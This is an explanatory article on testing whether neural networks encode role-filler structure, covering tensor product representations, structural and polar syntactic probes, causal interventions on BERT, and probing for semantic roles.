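# Testing trained neural networks for implicit role-filler structure

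## Roles, fillers and the question of hidden constituents

Many of the things people think and talk about have parts in a particular arrangement. A sentence has a subject and an object, a fraction has a numerator and a denominator, and a list has a first item and a last. Linguists and logicians usually describe such things with symbols, which are discrete units, such as words, that rules arrange into strings or trees. A neural network instead consists of many simple numerical units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. The network represents information with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Yet neural networks now do very well at language, arithmetic and computer code, where arrangement matters. Researchers have therefore asked whether the vectors of a trained network implicitly contain the same parts and positions that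 a linguist would write down in symbols.

Experiments can settle part of the question by finding out what the vectors hold, but part of it is philosophical, because people disagree about what it takes for a part to be "in" a vector.

### The binding problem

The simplest way to turn a sentence into a vector is to give each word its own vector and add them up. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2) and "dogs" is (3, 1). The two nouns add up to (4, 3) in both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", and "chase" adds the same vector to each, so the two sentences get the same vector although they describe different events. Averaging the word vectors also ignores word order. It makes "a law book" and "a book law" identical, as Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Researchers call this kind of code a bag of words because it records the words but not their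 order.

The same problem occurs outside English. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give examples from arithmetic (4 − 7 versus 7 − 4), logic ("if P, then Q" versus "if Q, then P") and computer code, where swapping a function's two inputs can change the result.

The sum does not record which word stands where. Cognitive scientists call the task of supplying this record the binding problem, and they usually have the brain in mind. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) quotes a 2014 definition by Gary Marcus and colleagues, who describe variable binding as "the transitory or permanent tying together of two bits of information". These are a variable, such as the X of an equation or the subject of a sentence, and its value.

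A filler is an element of a structure, such as the word "cats". A role is a position that a filler can occupy, such as "subject" or "third in the list". A binding links a filler to the role it occupies. "Cats chase dogs" has three bindings: "cats" as subject, "chase" as verb, and "dogs" as object. "Dogs chase cats" has the same fillers and roles, but two of its bindings differ because "cats" and "dogs" swap roles.

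### What counts as a constituent

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued on this ground against connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks made of simple units. They defended what they called the Classical view, on which thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to their form.

The argument depends on the notion of a constituent, which is a part of a complex representation that itself represents something. A vector of a thousand numbers trivially has a thousand parts, but the 212th number may not represent anything. So spreading a representation over many units does not by itself give it constituents.

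Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate this with two imaginary machines, both of which can infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The "A and B" on the tape physically includes an "A". Philosophers say that the A is tokened there, meaning that it physically occurs and is not merely recoverable by some procedure. The second machine is a small network with one node for "A and B" and another for "A", wired so that activity in the first excites the second. Its node for "A and B" has no part that means A. Only the label that a human wrote beside the node has such a part, and the network would run the same way without the label.

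Fodor and Pylyshyn's main reason for thinking the difference matters, even if both machines get the answer right, is a fact about people that they call systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". We would expect this if the two thoughts consist of the same constituents in different arrangements. But if each thought is a node with no internal structure, nothing prevents a mind from having one and lacking the other.

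They also considered an obvious fix, giving the network a primitive feature for every word in every role, such as John-subject and Mary-object. These features distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John", but they fail once there are two clauses, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates exactly the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". One can add finer features, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary, but then the number of features approaches the number of sentences. John-subject and John-object also have nothing in common except the spelling of their labels, so systematicity again goes unexplained.

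Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have constituents, since an engineer could wire one up to work as a symbol-processing computer. They held that the network would then be only the hardware, and the Classical theory would still be the right account of the mind. They also required that the physical symbols and their arrangement cause a Classical system's behaviour, so a machine that contained structured expressions but whose behaviour had some other cause would not qualify. This requirement matters for experiments with trained networks because finding a structure in a network's vectors does not establish that the structure affects what the network does.

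In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, van Gelder (1989) argued that a representation can be built out of parts in more than one way. In concatenative compositionality, every constituent is tokened whenever the complex representation is. Written English and logical formulas work this way. For example, the inscription "(P&Q)" contains an inscription of "P". Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building a complex representation from its constituents and for recovering them from it. The complex representation need not contain the constituents themselves.

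His example is a code that turns formulas into numbers, after a device of the logician Kurt Gödel. Let 3 stand for "not" and 5 for "P", and encode "not P" as

$$2^3 \times 3^5 = 8 \times 243 = 1944.$$

Factoring 1944 into primes (2³ × 3⁵) recovers the constituents, 3 and 5, as exponents, but neither digit appears in the numeral "1944". The code is therefore fully compositional in the functional sense but not in the concatenative sense.

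Van Gelder suggested that networks could use representations of the functional sort, and so have compositional structure without implementing a Classical machine. One of his examples was the tensor product representation, a vector code that Paul Smolensky had developed partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Philosophers have continued to argue about whether the constituents of such a code are tokened.

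### What a network holds, and where

Researchers look for constituents in a trained network's hidden states, the vectors it computes between its input and its output. Each hidden state is the activity of a group of units, with one number per unit. In the seven large language models that McCoy and colleagues examined, a hidden state has between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers, and nobody can identify a subject or a verb just by reading them.

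Many networks divide into an encoder, which turns the input into one or more vectors, and a decoder, which turns those vectors into the output. McCoy and colleagues trained one such network to reverse lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder compresses each list into a single vector, which is the decoder's only input. All ten copies of the network scored 100% on lists that were not in their training data. The vector must therefore carry both the letters and their positions. This does not show that the vector encodes them as fillers bound to roles, and most of the research is about whether networks that have such information encode it in that form.

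The list-reversing network is a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time and updates a hidden state after each item. The state after the last item can serve as a summary of the whole sequence, which is convenient for finding structure because there is only one vector to examine. As language technology, recurrent networks were slow to train and struggled with long texts.

The transformer is the design behind today's large language models. It splits a text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and processes them all in parallel. (Tokens in this sense have nothing to do with the philosophers' question of whether a constituent is tokened.) In Millière and Buckner's example, GPT-4 receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics". The tokens pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention lets the vector for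 one token draw on the vectors for others, with weights that depend on the text. When the model processes "it", for instance, self-attention can bring in information from the noun that "it" refers to.

A transformer keeps one vector per token in each layer. The input "Dogs jump." typically gives three vectors per layer, one for each word and one for the full stop. A ten-token sentence in a model with 25 layers gives 250 vectors. The large language models discussed here learn by predicting the next token, and each token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The vector for "Dogs" therefore cannot contain information from "jump". The full stop is the first token whose vector can combine information from the whole sentence, so some experimenters examine that vector.

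Moving from recurrent networks to transformers also changes what the experiments can show. A recurrent encoder has to pack a whole list into one vector, so it must solve a binding problem there. A transformer could leave each letter in the vector at its own position and combine very little. McCoy and colleagues worried about this, so they built a transformer whose decoder receives only one of the encoder's vectors, to force the whole list into that vector.

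### Tensor product representations

Most of the research on hidden role-filler structure either uses Smolensky's code or defines itself by contrast with it, so it is worth working through a case by hand. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, starts by giving a vector to every filler and a vector to every role. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies each number of the filler vector by each number of the role vector. This operation is the outer product, or tensor product, written ⊗, and its result is a table with a row for each number of the filler and a column for each number of the role. To represent a whole structure, one adds up the tables:

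$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector of the i-th filler and $r_i$ the vector of the role it occupies.

Let the fillers be a = (1, 2) for "cats" and b = (3, 1) for "dogs", and let the roles be r₁ = (1, 0) for subject and r₂ = (1, 1) for object. The verb can stay out of the example, since it is the same in both sentences. For "cats chase dogs" the two bindings and their sum are

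$$a \otimes r_1 + b \otimes r_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For "dogs chase cats" the fillers change places:

$$b \otimes r_1 + a \otimes r_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

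The tables differ only in their second column, whereas the plain sum of the two words is (4, 3) both times. That sum is the first column of each table because both role vectors begin with a 1.

A code that keeps two sentences apart is only useful if something can get the parts out again. Recovering the filler of a given role is called unbinding. For the subject role, the trick is to find a vector u₁ whose inner product with r₁ is 1 and whose inner product with r₂ is 0. (To take an inner product, one multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.) The vector u₁ = (1, −1) does it. Multiplying the first table by u₁ gives

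$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 - 3 \\ 3 - 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is "cats". For the object role the unbinding vector is u₂ = (0, 1), and it returns (3, 1), "dogs". Applied to the second table, the same u₁ returns (3, 1), as it should, since dogs are now doing the chasing. Notice that the unbinding vectors depend only on the roles. They work for any filler whatever, including a word that has never been a subject before, and this is how the code gets the kind of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

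Smolensky proved that exact unbinding is always possible when each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Independent vectors for n roles need at least n numbers each, so adding a verb role to the example would require role vectors of length three. A simpler procedure uses the role vector itself in place of the unbinding vector. It recovers the filler, apart from a scaling factor, when the role vectors are at right angles to one another. Otherwise, the result includes other fillers too. In the example, multiplying the first table by r₁ gives (4, 3), an equal mixture of "cats" and "dogs". The other fillers contribute less when the roles overlap less, and McCoy and colleagues note that in practice unbinding can be quite accurate even when the role vectors are not independent.

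The formula leaves the choice of roles open. A choice of roles for a class of structures is called a role scheme, and different schemes can fit the same data. Smolensky uses the string "aba" as an example. A positional scheme describes it as an "a" in first place, a "b" in second and an "a" in third. A scheme based on neighbours describes it as an "a" between the left edge and "b", a "b" between two "a"s, and an "a" between "b" and the right edge. The neighbour scheme is useful for rules that depend on context, as many rules of pronunciation do, but it gives "aaa" and "aaaa" the same set of bindings and so cannot distinguish them. The most extreme scheme gives every filler the same role r. Then a ⊗ r + b ⊗ r equals (a + b) ⊗ r, which is equivalent to a bag of words. The bag of words is therefore a useful baseline. If it describes a network's vectors as well as a richer scheme does, there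 is no evidence that those vectors encode order.

Nothing obliges a trained network to lay its numbers out in a readable table. Written as one list, the table for "cats chase dogs" is (4, 3, 3, 1), but the same structure could survive in a stretched, rotated and shifted form in which no number means anything by itself. McCoy and colleagues allow for this by looking for vectors of the form

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + c,$$

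where W is a fixed matrix and c a fixed vector. As long as W does not collapse distinctions, another linear operation can undo it, so the fillers remain recoverable.

Smolensky proposed the tensor product code as a way to design networks. In 1990 he thought learning methods were too weak for a network to find a representation of language by itself, and he added that if one ever did, someone would still have to explain how the representation worked. Networks have since learned representations of language, and the question now is whether those representations resemble his design. Fitting a tensor product formula to a network's hidden states is one way to find out.

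### Kinds of test

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells a puzzle in the philosophy of language, from Gareth Evans, that shows why several tests are necessary. Imagine a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Another has memorised a separate rule for each sentence. They behave identically on those hundred sentences. Evans saw two ways to tell them apart. A tester could introduce a new name in one sentence and see who understands it in the others, or could, in principle, inspect the speakers' internal states. The second option has mostly remained hypothetical for people, but researchers can inspect and alter every internal number in a neural network.

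Researchers have used that access in five main ways.

- They read a property out. A probe, which is a small model trained for the purpose, tries to recover something like a word's role from the hidden states. Success shows that the states carry the information in a form the probe can extract, whether or not the network itself uses it.
- They score the geometry. A measure compares the distances between hidden states with the differences between the structures behind them, or checks how well combinations of part vectors reproduce the states. A good score shows that the way the inputs are composed accounts for much of how the states lie in relation to one another.
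- They rebuild the whole state. A vector computed from fillers and roles replaces the network's own, and the rest of the network runs on from there. If the outputs stay correct, the formula has kept what the rest of the network needs for the task.
- They edit a part. The experimenter subtracts one role-filler pair from a hidden state and adds another, for example putting "dogs" where "cats" was. If the output changes to match, the network's behaviour depends on that part in the way the hypothesis predicts.
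- They predict unseen combinations. The experimenter fits the formula without certain pairs, say without any sentence that has "cats" as its subject, and then tries it on sentences that do. Success shows that the network combines fillers with roles at least partly by a common rule, and does not merely keep a separate code for each pair.

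## Reading syntactic trees from word vectors

Grammar is a convenient place to look for hidden structure because linguists have already annotated the structure of many thousands of sentences by hand. Most of this research uses dependency trees. In a dependency tree, every word is a node, and an edge connects each word to its head, the word it depends on. In "dogs chase cats", the verb "chase" is the root, and both nouns depend on it. Each edge runs from head to dependent and has a label for the type of relation, such as subject or object.

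A syntactic tree is more abstract than word order. *Schrödinger's Tree* (Kulmizev and Nivre, 2021) compares "the dog chased the cat from the room" with its Finnish translation. The two sentences have a similar syntactic structure, but English marks the subject and object by position, while Finnish marks them with case endings and allows almost any order. A sentence can also have two structures, as in "she saw the man with the telescope". Dependency trees are only one way to describe syntactic structure. Other theories group words into nested phrases, and Kulmizev and Nivre note that converting one kind of description into the other loses information. An experiment that looks for dependency trees therefore compares the network with one family of linguistic theories.

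### Trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, used distance to connect discrete syntactic trees to hidden states, which are lists of continuous numbers. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of edges on the path between them. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one edge from "was", while "store" is four edges away, even though it is next to "was" in the sentence. The distances between all pairs of words determine the shape of the tree, because two words at distance 1 are joined by an edge.

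Hidden states carry much besides syntax, so there is no reason to expect the raw distances between them to match a tree. The hypothesis is that some linear transformation, a matrix B, picks out a part of the space where they do match. If $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the hidden states of two words in the same layer, the probe's prediction for their tree distance is $p_{ij} = \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$, the squared length of the difference after the transformation. Training chooses B to make the total error

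$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{n_s^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| p_{ij} - t_{ij} \right|$$

as small as possible. Here $t_{ij}$ is the true tree distance, s runs over a set of annotated sentences, and $n_s$ is the number of words in sentence s. The language model itself does not change. To parse a new sentence, one computes the predicted distance for every pair of words and takes the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of edges that connects all the words with the smallest total distance.

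A second probe estimates each word's depth in the tree. It uses a separate matrix $B$, trained so that $\|Bh_i\|^2$ matches the number of edges between word $i$ and the root. Of two connected words, the deeper one is the dependent, so depth gives the direction of each edge, which distances alone do not.

Suppose that B maps "chase" to (0, 0), "dogs" to (1, 0) and "cats" to (0, 1). The squared distance from "chase" to each noun is 1, and the squared distance between the nouns is 1² + 1² = 2, which match the distances in the tree. The minimum spanning tree consists of the two edges of length 1. The squared lengths of the three vectors are 0, 1 and 1, which match the words' depths in the tree.

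The example shows why squaring helps. With ordinary distances, the two nouns would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb to be 2 apart, and a third dependent could not be placed because it would have to lie opposite both of them. With squared distances, each new dependent can be placed in a direction at right angles to the others. Hewitt's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* reports that squared distances also worked considerably better in practice.

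The tree for "cats chase dogs" also joins both nouns to the verb, so the correct distances are again 1, 1 and 2, and the correct depths are again 0, 1 and 1. A perfect structural probe would therefore give the same answer for both sentences. The distances give an unlabelled, undirected tree, which shows which words are grammatically linked but not which noun is the subject. Adding depth shows that the verb is the head of both nouns, but still does not distinguish the nouns from each other.

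The original experiments tested the language models ELMo, a recurrent network, and BERT, a transformer trained to guess missing words from the text on both sides of the gap. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a large hand-parsed collection. Hewitt and Manning also applied the probe to three baselines whose vectors should contain no learned grammar. ELMo0 computes each word's vector from its letters alone, while Decay0 and Proj0 mix in context by simple means that do not involve learning to parse. The probe found trees in ELMo and BERT but not in the baselines, which is evidence that B was not doing all the parsing by itself.

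Researchers usually report two scores. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true edges that appear in the predicted tree, and a rank correlation measures how well the predicted distances order all the pairs of words. Both scores depend heavily on the model and the sentences. A 2021 replication on English with a multilingual BERT gave a UUAS of 58% and a correlation of 0.74. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) fitted structural probes to 13 models. Each model's best layer gave a UUAS of 56% to 67% and a correlation of 0.65 to 0.76. Scores rose to a plateau in the middle layers and declined somewhat towards the output. The linear probe therefore recovers much of the tree but misses at least a third of the edges on these sentences.

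The replication comes from White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, who suspected that a linear map was too restrictive. If x is the squared distance that the original probe predicts, their most successful version replaces it with

$$2 - 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{x}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which rises steadily for nearby words and levels off at 2 for distant ones. The number σ controls how soon it levels off. UUAS improved in all six languages they tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and pointed out that the formula resembles the one BERT uses for self-attention.

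The improvement does not establish that conclusion. The new distance increases with the old one, so for any given B the two rank word pairs in the same order and produce the same spanning tree. A linear probe with the same B would score just as well. The new formula makes a difference during training, where it reduces the influence of distant pairs and lets B fit the close neighbours that determine the tree. White and colleagues mention this emphasis on nearby words as a partial explanation for their results, since the new formula gave the best correlation over all distances in only two of the six languages.

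### Adding the type and direction of a relation

In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the missing labels. Their polar probe is also a single linear map, but it uses angle as well as distance. Subtracting the vectors of two connected words gives an arrow from one word to the other. Training makes the arrows for relations of the same type parallel and those for different types perpendicular, while still requiring squared distances to match the tree. Adding up the arrows of each type gives a typical arrow for "subject", another for "object", and so on. A new edge gets the label whose typical arrow is most nearly parallel to its own, and whether the two arrows point the same way or opposite ways shows which word is the head.

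In the small example, let (1, 0) be the arrow from a verb to its subject and (0, 1) the arrow from a verb to its object. "Dogs chase cats" puts "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1), and "Cats chase dogs" should swap them. The distances are the same as before, but the arrows now identify the subject.

The experimenters tested how reliably the angle between two arrows shows whether they are of the same type. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74% and the untransformed hidden states 80%, where chance is 50%. The hidden states' score is surprisingly high, probably because nouns, verbs and other word classes already form clusters, and knowing the classes of two words narrows down how they can be related. A polar probe trained on a language model with random weights scored 50%, so the probe could not create the pattern by itself.

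A stricter score counts an edge as correct only if its position, direction and label are all right. The best layers reached 70.2% in BERT-large, 62.9% in Llama-2-7B and 60.6% in Mistral-7B. In Llama-2, this was roughly 90% better than the structural probe. The whole gain came from identifying the type and direction of edges, since the polar probe found no more edges than the structural probe. The polar probe worked best with 128 dimensions, about a tenth of the size of a hidden state or less. Diego-Simón and colleagues contrast this with the expectation, which they trace to Smolensky's early work, that representing whole trees as vectors would take a very large number of dimensions.

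They also examined sentences with nested clauses. The main clause had almost the same layout in the probe's space in "The book fascinates my teacher" and "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". This would be expected if "subject" has a consistent direction regardless of what surrounds it, and it makes the polar probe the closest of these methods to a test for roles.

The test is still limited because a transformer has a separate vector for each token, and the probe compares those vectors with one another. The result therefore does not show that any single vector holds several fillers bound to several roles. A grammatical subject also need not be the one who acts, as in "the cats were chased". *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) applies the method to meaning instead of syntax.

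### Word meaning, distance and depth

A probe could find many of the right edges without using any grammar. "Dogs" and "bark" often belong together, so vectors that encode only the meanings of words might reveal part of the tree. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this by training probes on ordinary English and then testing them on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", in which many of the words had been replaced by pronounceable nonsense with the same grammatical endings. The correct trees did not change, so probes that relied on syntax alone should have scored as well as they did on ordinary English.

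The probes' scores fell for all three models, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One of the two probes was a variant trained to get the spanning tree right. Its UUAS dropped by 15.4 percentage points on average, though BERT still beat the best baseline by 20.4 points. The structural probe did worse. Its correlation score was compared with that of a baseline that ignores the words and always returns the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by connecting each word to the next.

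These baselines do well partly because there are few possible undirected, unlabelled trees. A five-word sentence has only 125, and some are much more common than others. With directions and 36 possible labels, there are over a billion. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because the probes were trained on normal sentences and may have relied on meaning that was useful there, even if the models also encode grammar separately. Testing this would require training the probes on nonsense sentences too, and there were not enough invented words for that.

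In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues looked for other shortcuts by testing the structural and polar probes on natural text and on 80,000 artificial sentences. They varied the number of words between a head and its dependent, the depth of the relation in the tree, and the surprisal of the words. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model gives a word in its context, so unlikely words have high surprisal.

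The probes' accuracy depended on distance and depth but hardly on surprisal. When adverbs placed a verb three words away from its subject, accuracy on that link fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the deepest relations in natural text, the probes did no better than the untransformed hidden states. In sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb are the deepest but also the closest together. The probes found that link more easily than the outer ones, so closeness in the sentence evidently matters more than depth.

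Even one prepositional phrase between the subject and verb could mislead the polar probe. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", for example, it tended to connect "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Mistakes were more common when both nouns were singular or both plural, so that the verb's form did not show which one was the subject. Hewitt's account had given four examples of the opposite, in which the subject stayed close to its verb despite the nouns between them. The larger test shows that those examples were not typical of newer models, although BERT-large, which reads in both directions, made this mistake less often than the others.

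Invented words cause problems for the probes, but surprising words do not. These results are compatible if the probes rely on what words mean and not on how expected they are, since the model has learned meanings for the surprising words but not for the invented ones. As for distance, Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most relations in the training text connect adjacent words, which would teach any probe to favour neighbours. The language models themselves may also encode distant relations less accurately, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. An overall UUAS hides such differences, because correct results on many easy edges can offset errors on a few hard ones. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) therefore calculates the score separately for each of 42 types of relation.

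### How trees build up across layers

A network might work out small phrases first and then assemble them, or find the main verb first and fill in the details. *Derivational Probing* (2025) compares these possibilities by fitting a structural probe at every layer and noting where the score for each part of the tree improves. If S(ℓ) is the UUAS for some part at layer ℓ, the "expected layer" of that part is

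$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,\big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}{\sum_{\ell} \big(S(\ell) - S(\ell-1)\big)}.$$

For instance, if a score rises from 0.2 to 0.5 at layer 1, to 0.6 at layer 2, and then stays there, the expected layer is (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.4 = 1.25. The probe at each layer reads a weighted average of that layer and all those below it, so the score is cumulative.

In single-clause English sentences, BERT built its trees from the bottom up. The edges inside subject and object phrases appeared in lower layers than the edges that connect the main verb to its direct dependents. In GPT-2, both kinds of edge appeared at about the same depth.

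The experimenters then gave BERT pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base preferred the correct version in 984 of 1,000 cases and BERT-large in 983. The links to the main verb tended to form too early when BERT-base failed and too late when BERT-large failed. *Derivational Probing* suggests from this that there is an optimal time to build the overall structure. That conclusion is tentative because there were only 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and the two models showed opposite timing patterns.

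### Does the network use the tree?

Finding trees with a probe does not show that a language model's predictions depend on them. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) draws on work by Harding to set out three requirements for saying that a network represents a property. The network's hidden states must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be able to get the property wrong. A successful probe meets the first requirement. If the network meets the second, removing the information should make its performance worse. If it meets the third, correcting the information should make its performance better. The review describes one successful correction, in which researchers used a probe for singular and plural to adjust the states of a recurrent network, which improved its verb agreement.

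Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tried something similar with whole trees. They chose sentences with two possible structures, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ... falling", and had BERT fill the gap. The missing word should be "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. They adjusted BERT's hidden states at one layer in small steps until a trained probe decoded one of the two trees from them. They then ran the remaining layers on the altered states and checked whether BERT's choice of word had changed to match that tree.

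Altering the network's states changed its predictions when a distance probe guided the changes. A three-layer distance probe worked better than the linear one. Using it to alter states towards the "were" tree made plural verbs significantly more likely at any layer from 6 to 14. A second set of ambiguous sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ... ran", gave similar results. Changes guided by the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also read trees accurately. A probe's accuracy at reading a property is therefore a poor guide to whether the network relies on the property in that form.

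The same method had little effect on a version of BERT further trained to answer questions. Tucker and colleagues gave it sentences like "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and asked who was desperate. According to the probe, the altered states contained the intended tree, but the model's answers did not reliably follow it. The researchers suggest that this model may have stopped using syntax for its task. It may also have kept the same information in parts of its hidden states that the probe did not detect and the change did not affect.

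Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with more readable trees also have better grammar, without altering the models. They fitted three kinds of syntactic probe to 32 open models and compared the probes' scores with the models' results on BLiMP, which has 67 test sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. None of the probes was a statistically significant predictor of overall performance. For the structural probe, differences in UUAS accounted for only about 5% of the variation between models. Agreement between words like "himself" and an earlier noun was the only one of 13 areas of grammar to show a significant relationship. The researchers advised caution even there, because a control probe unrelated to syntax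 predicted a different area of grammar.

Comparing models cannot rule out that each one uses its tree, because all 32 might use syntax in the same way and differ only in how easily a linear map can extract it. The sentence-level results are harder to reconcile with that possibility. For difficult items, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the one edge that should decide the answer, such as the link between a subject and its verb. In three of the four test sets, finding that edge and choosing the right sentence coincided only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

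Part of that mismatch could come from the probes, which often attach a verb to the nearest noun even when the model may have identified the right subject. This would not undermine the causal result for BERT, which depends on the effect of a change rather than on how often the probe is right. But BERT dates from 2018, and the 32 models in the later comparison have at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

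## Reading who did what to whom from word vectors

Two nouns can depend on the same verb in a syntactic tree even though one names the attacker and the other the victim. Linguists describe this difference with semantic roles. A predicate is a word, usually a verb, that expresses an event or state, and its arguments are the phrases that name the participants. An argument's semantic role is the part its participant plays. The agent performs the action, the patient undergoes it, and other roles include recipient, place and time. "Agent" is a role, and the noun that names whoever acts is its filler.

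Semantic roles often coincide with grammatical ones, but not always. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* with sentences about a tiger and a panther. "The tiger punched the panther" and "the panther was punched by the tiger" describe the same event. The tiger is the agent in both, but the subject only in the first. In "the tiger was punched by the panther", the tiger is the subject and the patient. A probe that identifies subjects therefore does not necessarily identify agents.

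### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, devised a general method for reading relations between words from a language model. Given "Mary pushed John", the model, whose weights stay fixed, processes the whole sentence and returns a vector for every token. The experimenters mark two spans, the predicate "pushed" and one argument, such as "Mary". A probe combines the vectors in each span into one vector by a weighted average with learned weights. It then concatenates the two vectors and passes them to a small two-layer network, which scores every possible label between 0 and 1. Training raises the score of the correct label, which for "Mary" is the agent.

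The method is called edge probing because it treats each relation as a labelled edge between two spans. The probe receives only those spans' vectors, so any information it uses from the rest of the sentence must already be in them. Its task is easier than a full parser's because the experimenters supply the positions of the arguments.

For comparison, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on each word's vector before the model mixes in any context. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels the probe finds.

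| What the probe predicts | ELMo, words alone | ELMo, in context | BERT-large, words alone | BERT-large, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core roles, such as agent and patient | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Other roles, such as purpose and cause | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Finer properties, such as whether a participant is aware of the event | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |

On core roles, context closed about three quarters of the gap between BERT-large's baseline and a perfect score. It helped less with the other labels, which depend less on grammar. The gain was even smaller on a second set of sentences annotated for the finer properties, where BERT-large's score rose from 81.6 to 84.1.

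The baseline is high because words alone reveal a lot about their roles. Adding the context-free vectors of the two words on each side let a probe reach 80% to 90% of ELMo's performance on core roles. The gain from context shows that contextual vectors carry information about roles beyond word identity, but much of that information could come from local cues such as "was" and "by".

The probe may also compute some of the role information itself. If the noun's vector indicates "subject" and the verb's vector indicates "passive", a two-layer probe that receives both can combine them and output "patient", even if the language model does not represent patients as such. These results also concern models from 2018 and earlier, tested mostly on news and web text, where such shortcuts are common.

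### Nouns in unlikely roles

In "the chef chopped the onion", anyone can guess who chopped what from the meanings of the words alone. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, looked for sentences in which this guess would be wrong. They trained probes on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary English sentences. Each probe classified a noun as subject or object from its vector in a single layer of BERT or GPT-2. Another probe did the same from context-free word vectors. If this probe misclassified a noun, they counted the noun as non-prototypical, meaning that its role was not the one its meaning would suggest.

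The probes were accurate at every layer for prototypical nouns, but only from about the middle of the network for non-prototypical nouns. In the early layers, the vectors for non-prototypical nouns mostly reflected the word's usual role. An average over all sentences would have hidden this difference, because prototypical nouns are much more common.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also swapped subjects and objects to produce sentences like "the onion chopped the chef". In the higher layers, the probes usually classified the nouns correctly in both versions. Since both versions had the same words, knowing which words were in the sentence was not enough to do this. As a further control, they scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. Probes trained and tested on these sentences scored close to chance on non-prototypical nouns, so knowing roughly whether a noun comes early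 or late is not enough either.

Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, suspect that such results depend on animacy, since chefs are animate and onions are not. This objection is weaker here because the chef is animate in both positions. But the swapped sentences were active, so the subject was usually also the agent, and the probe could have learned to recognise either.

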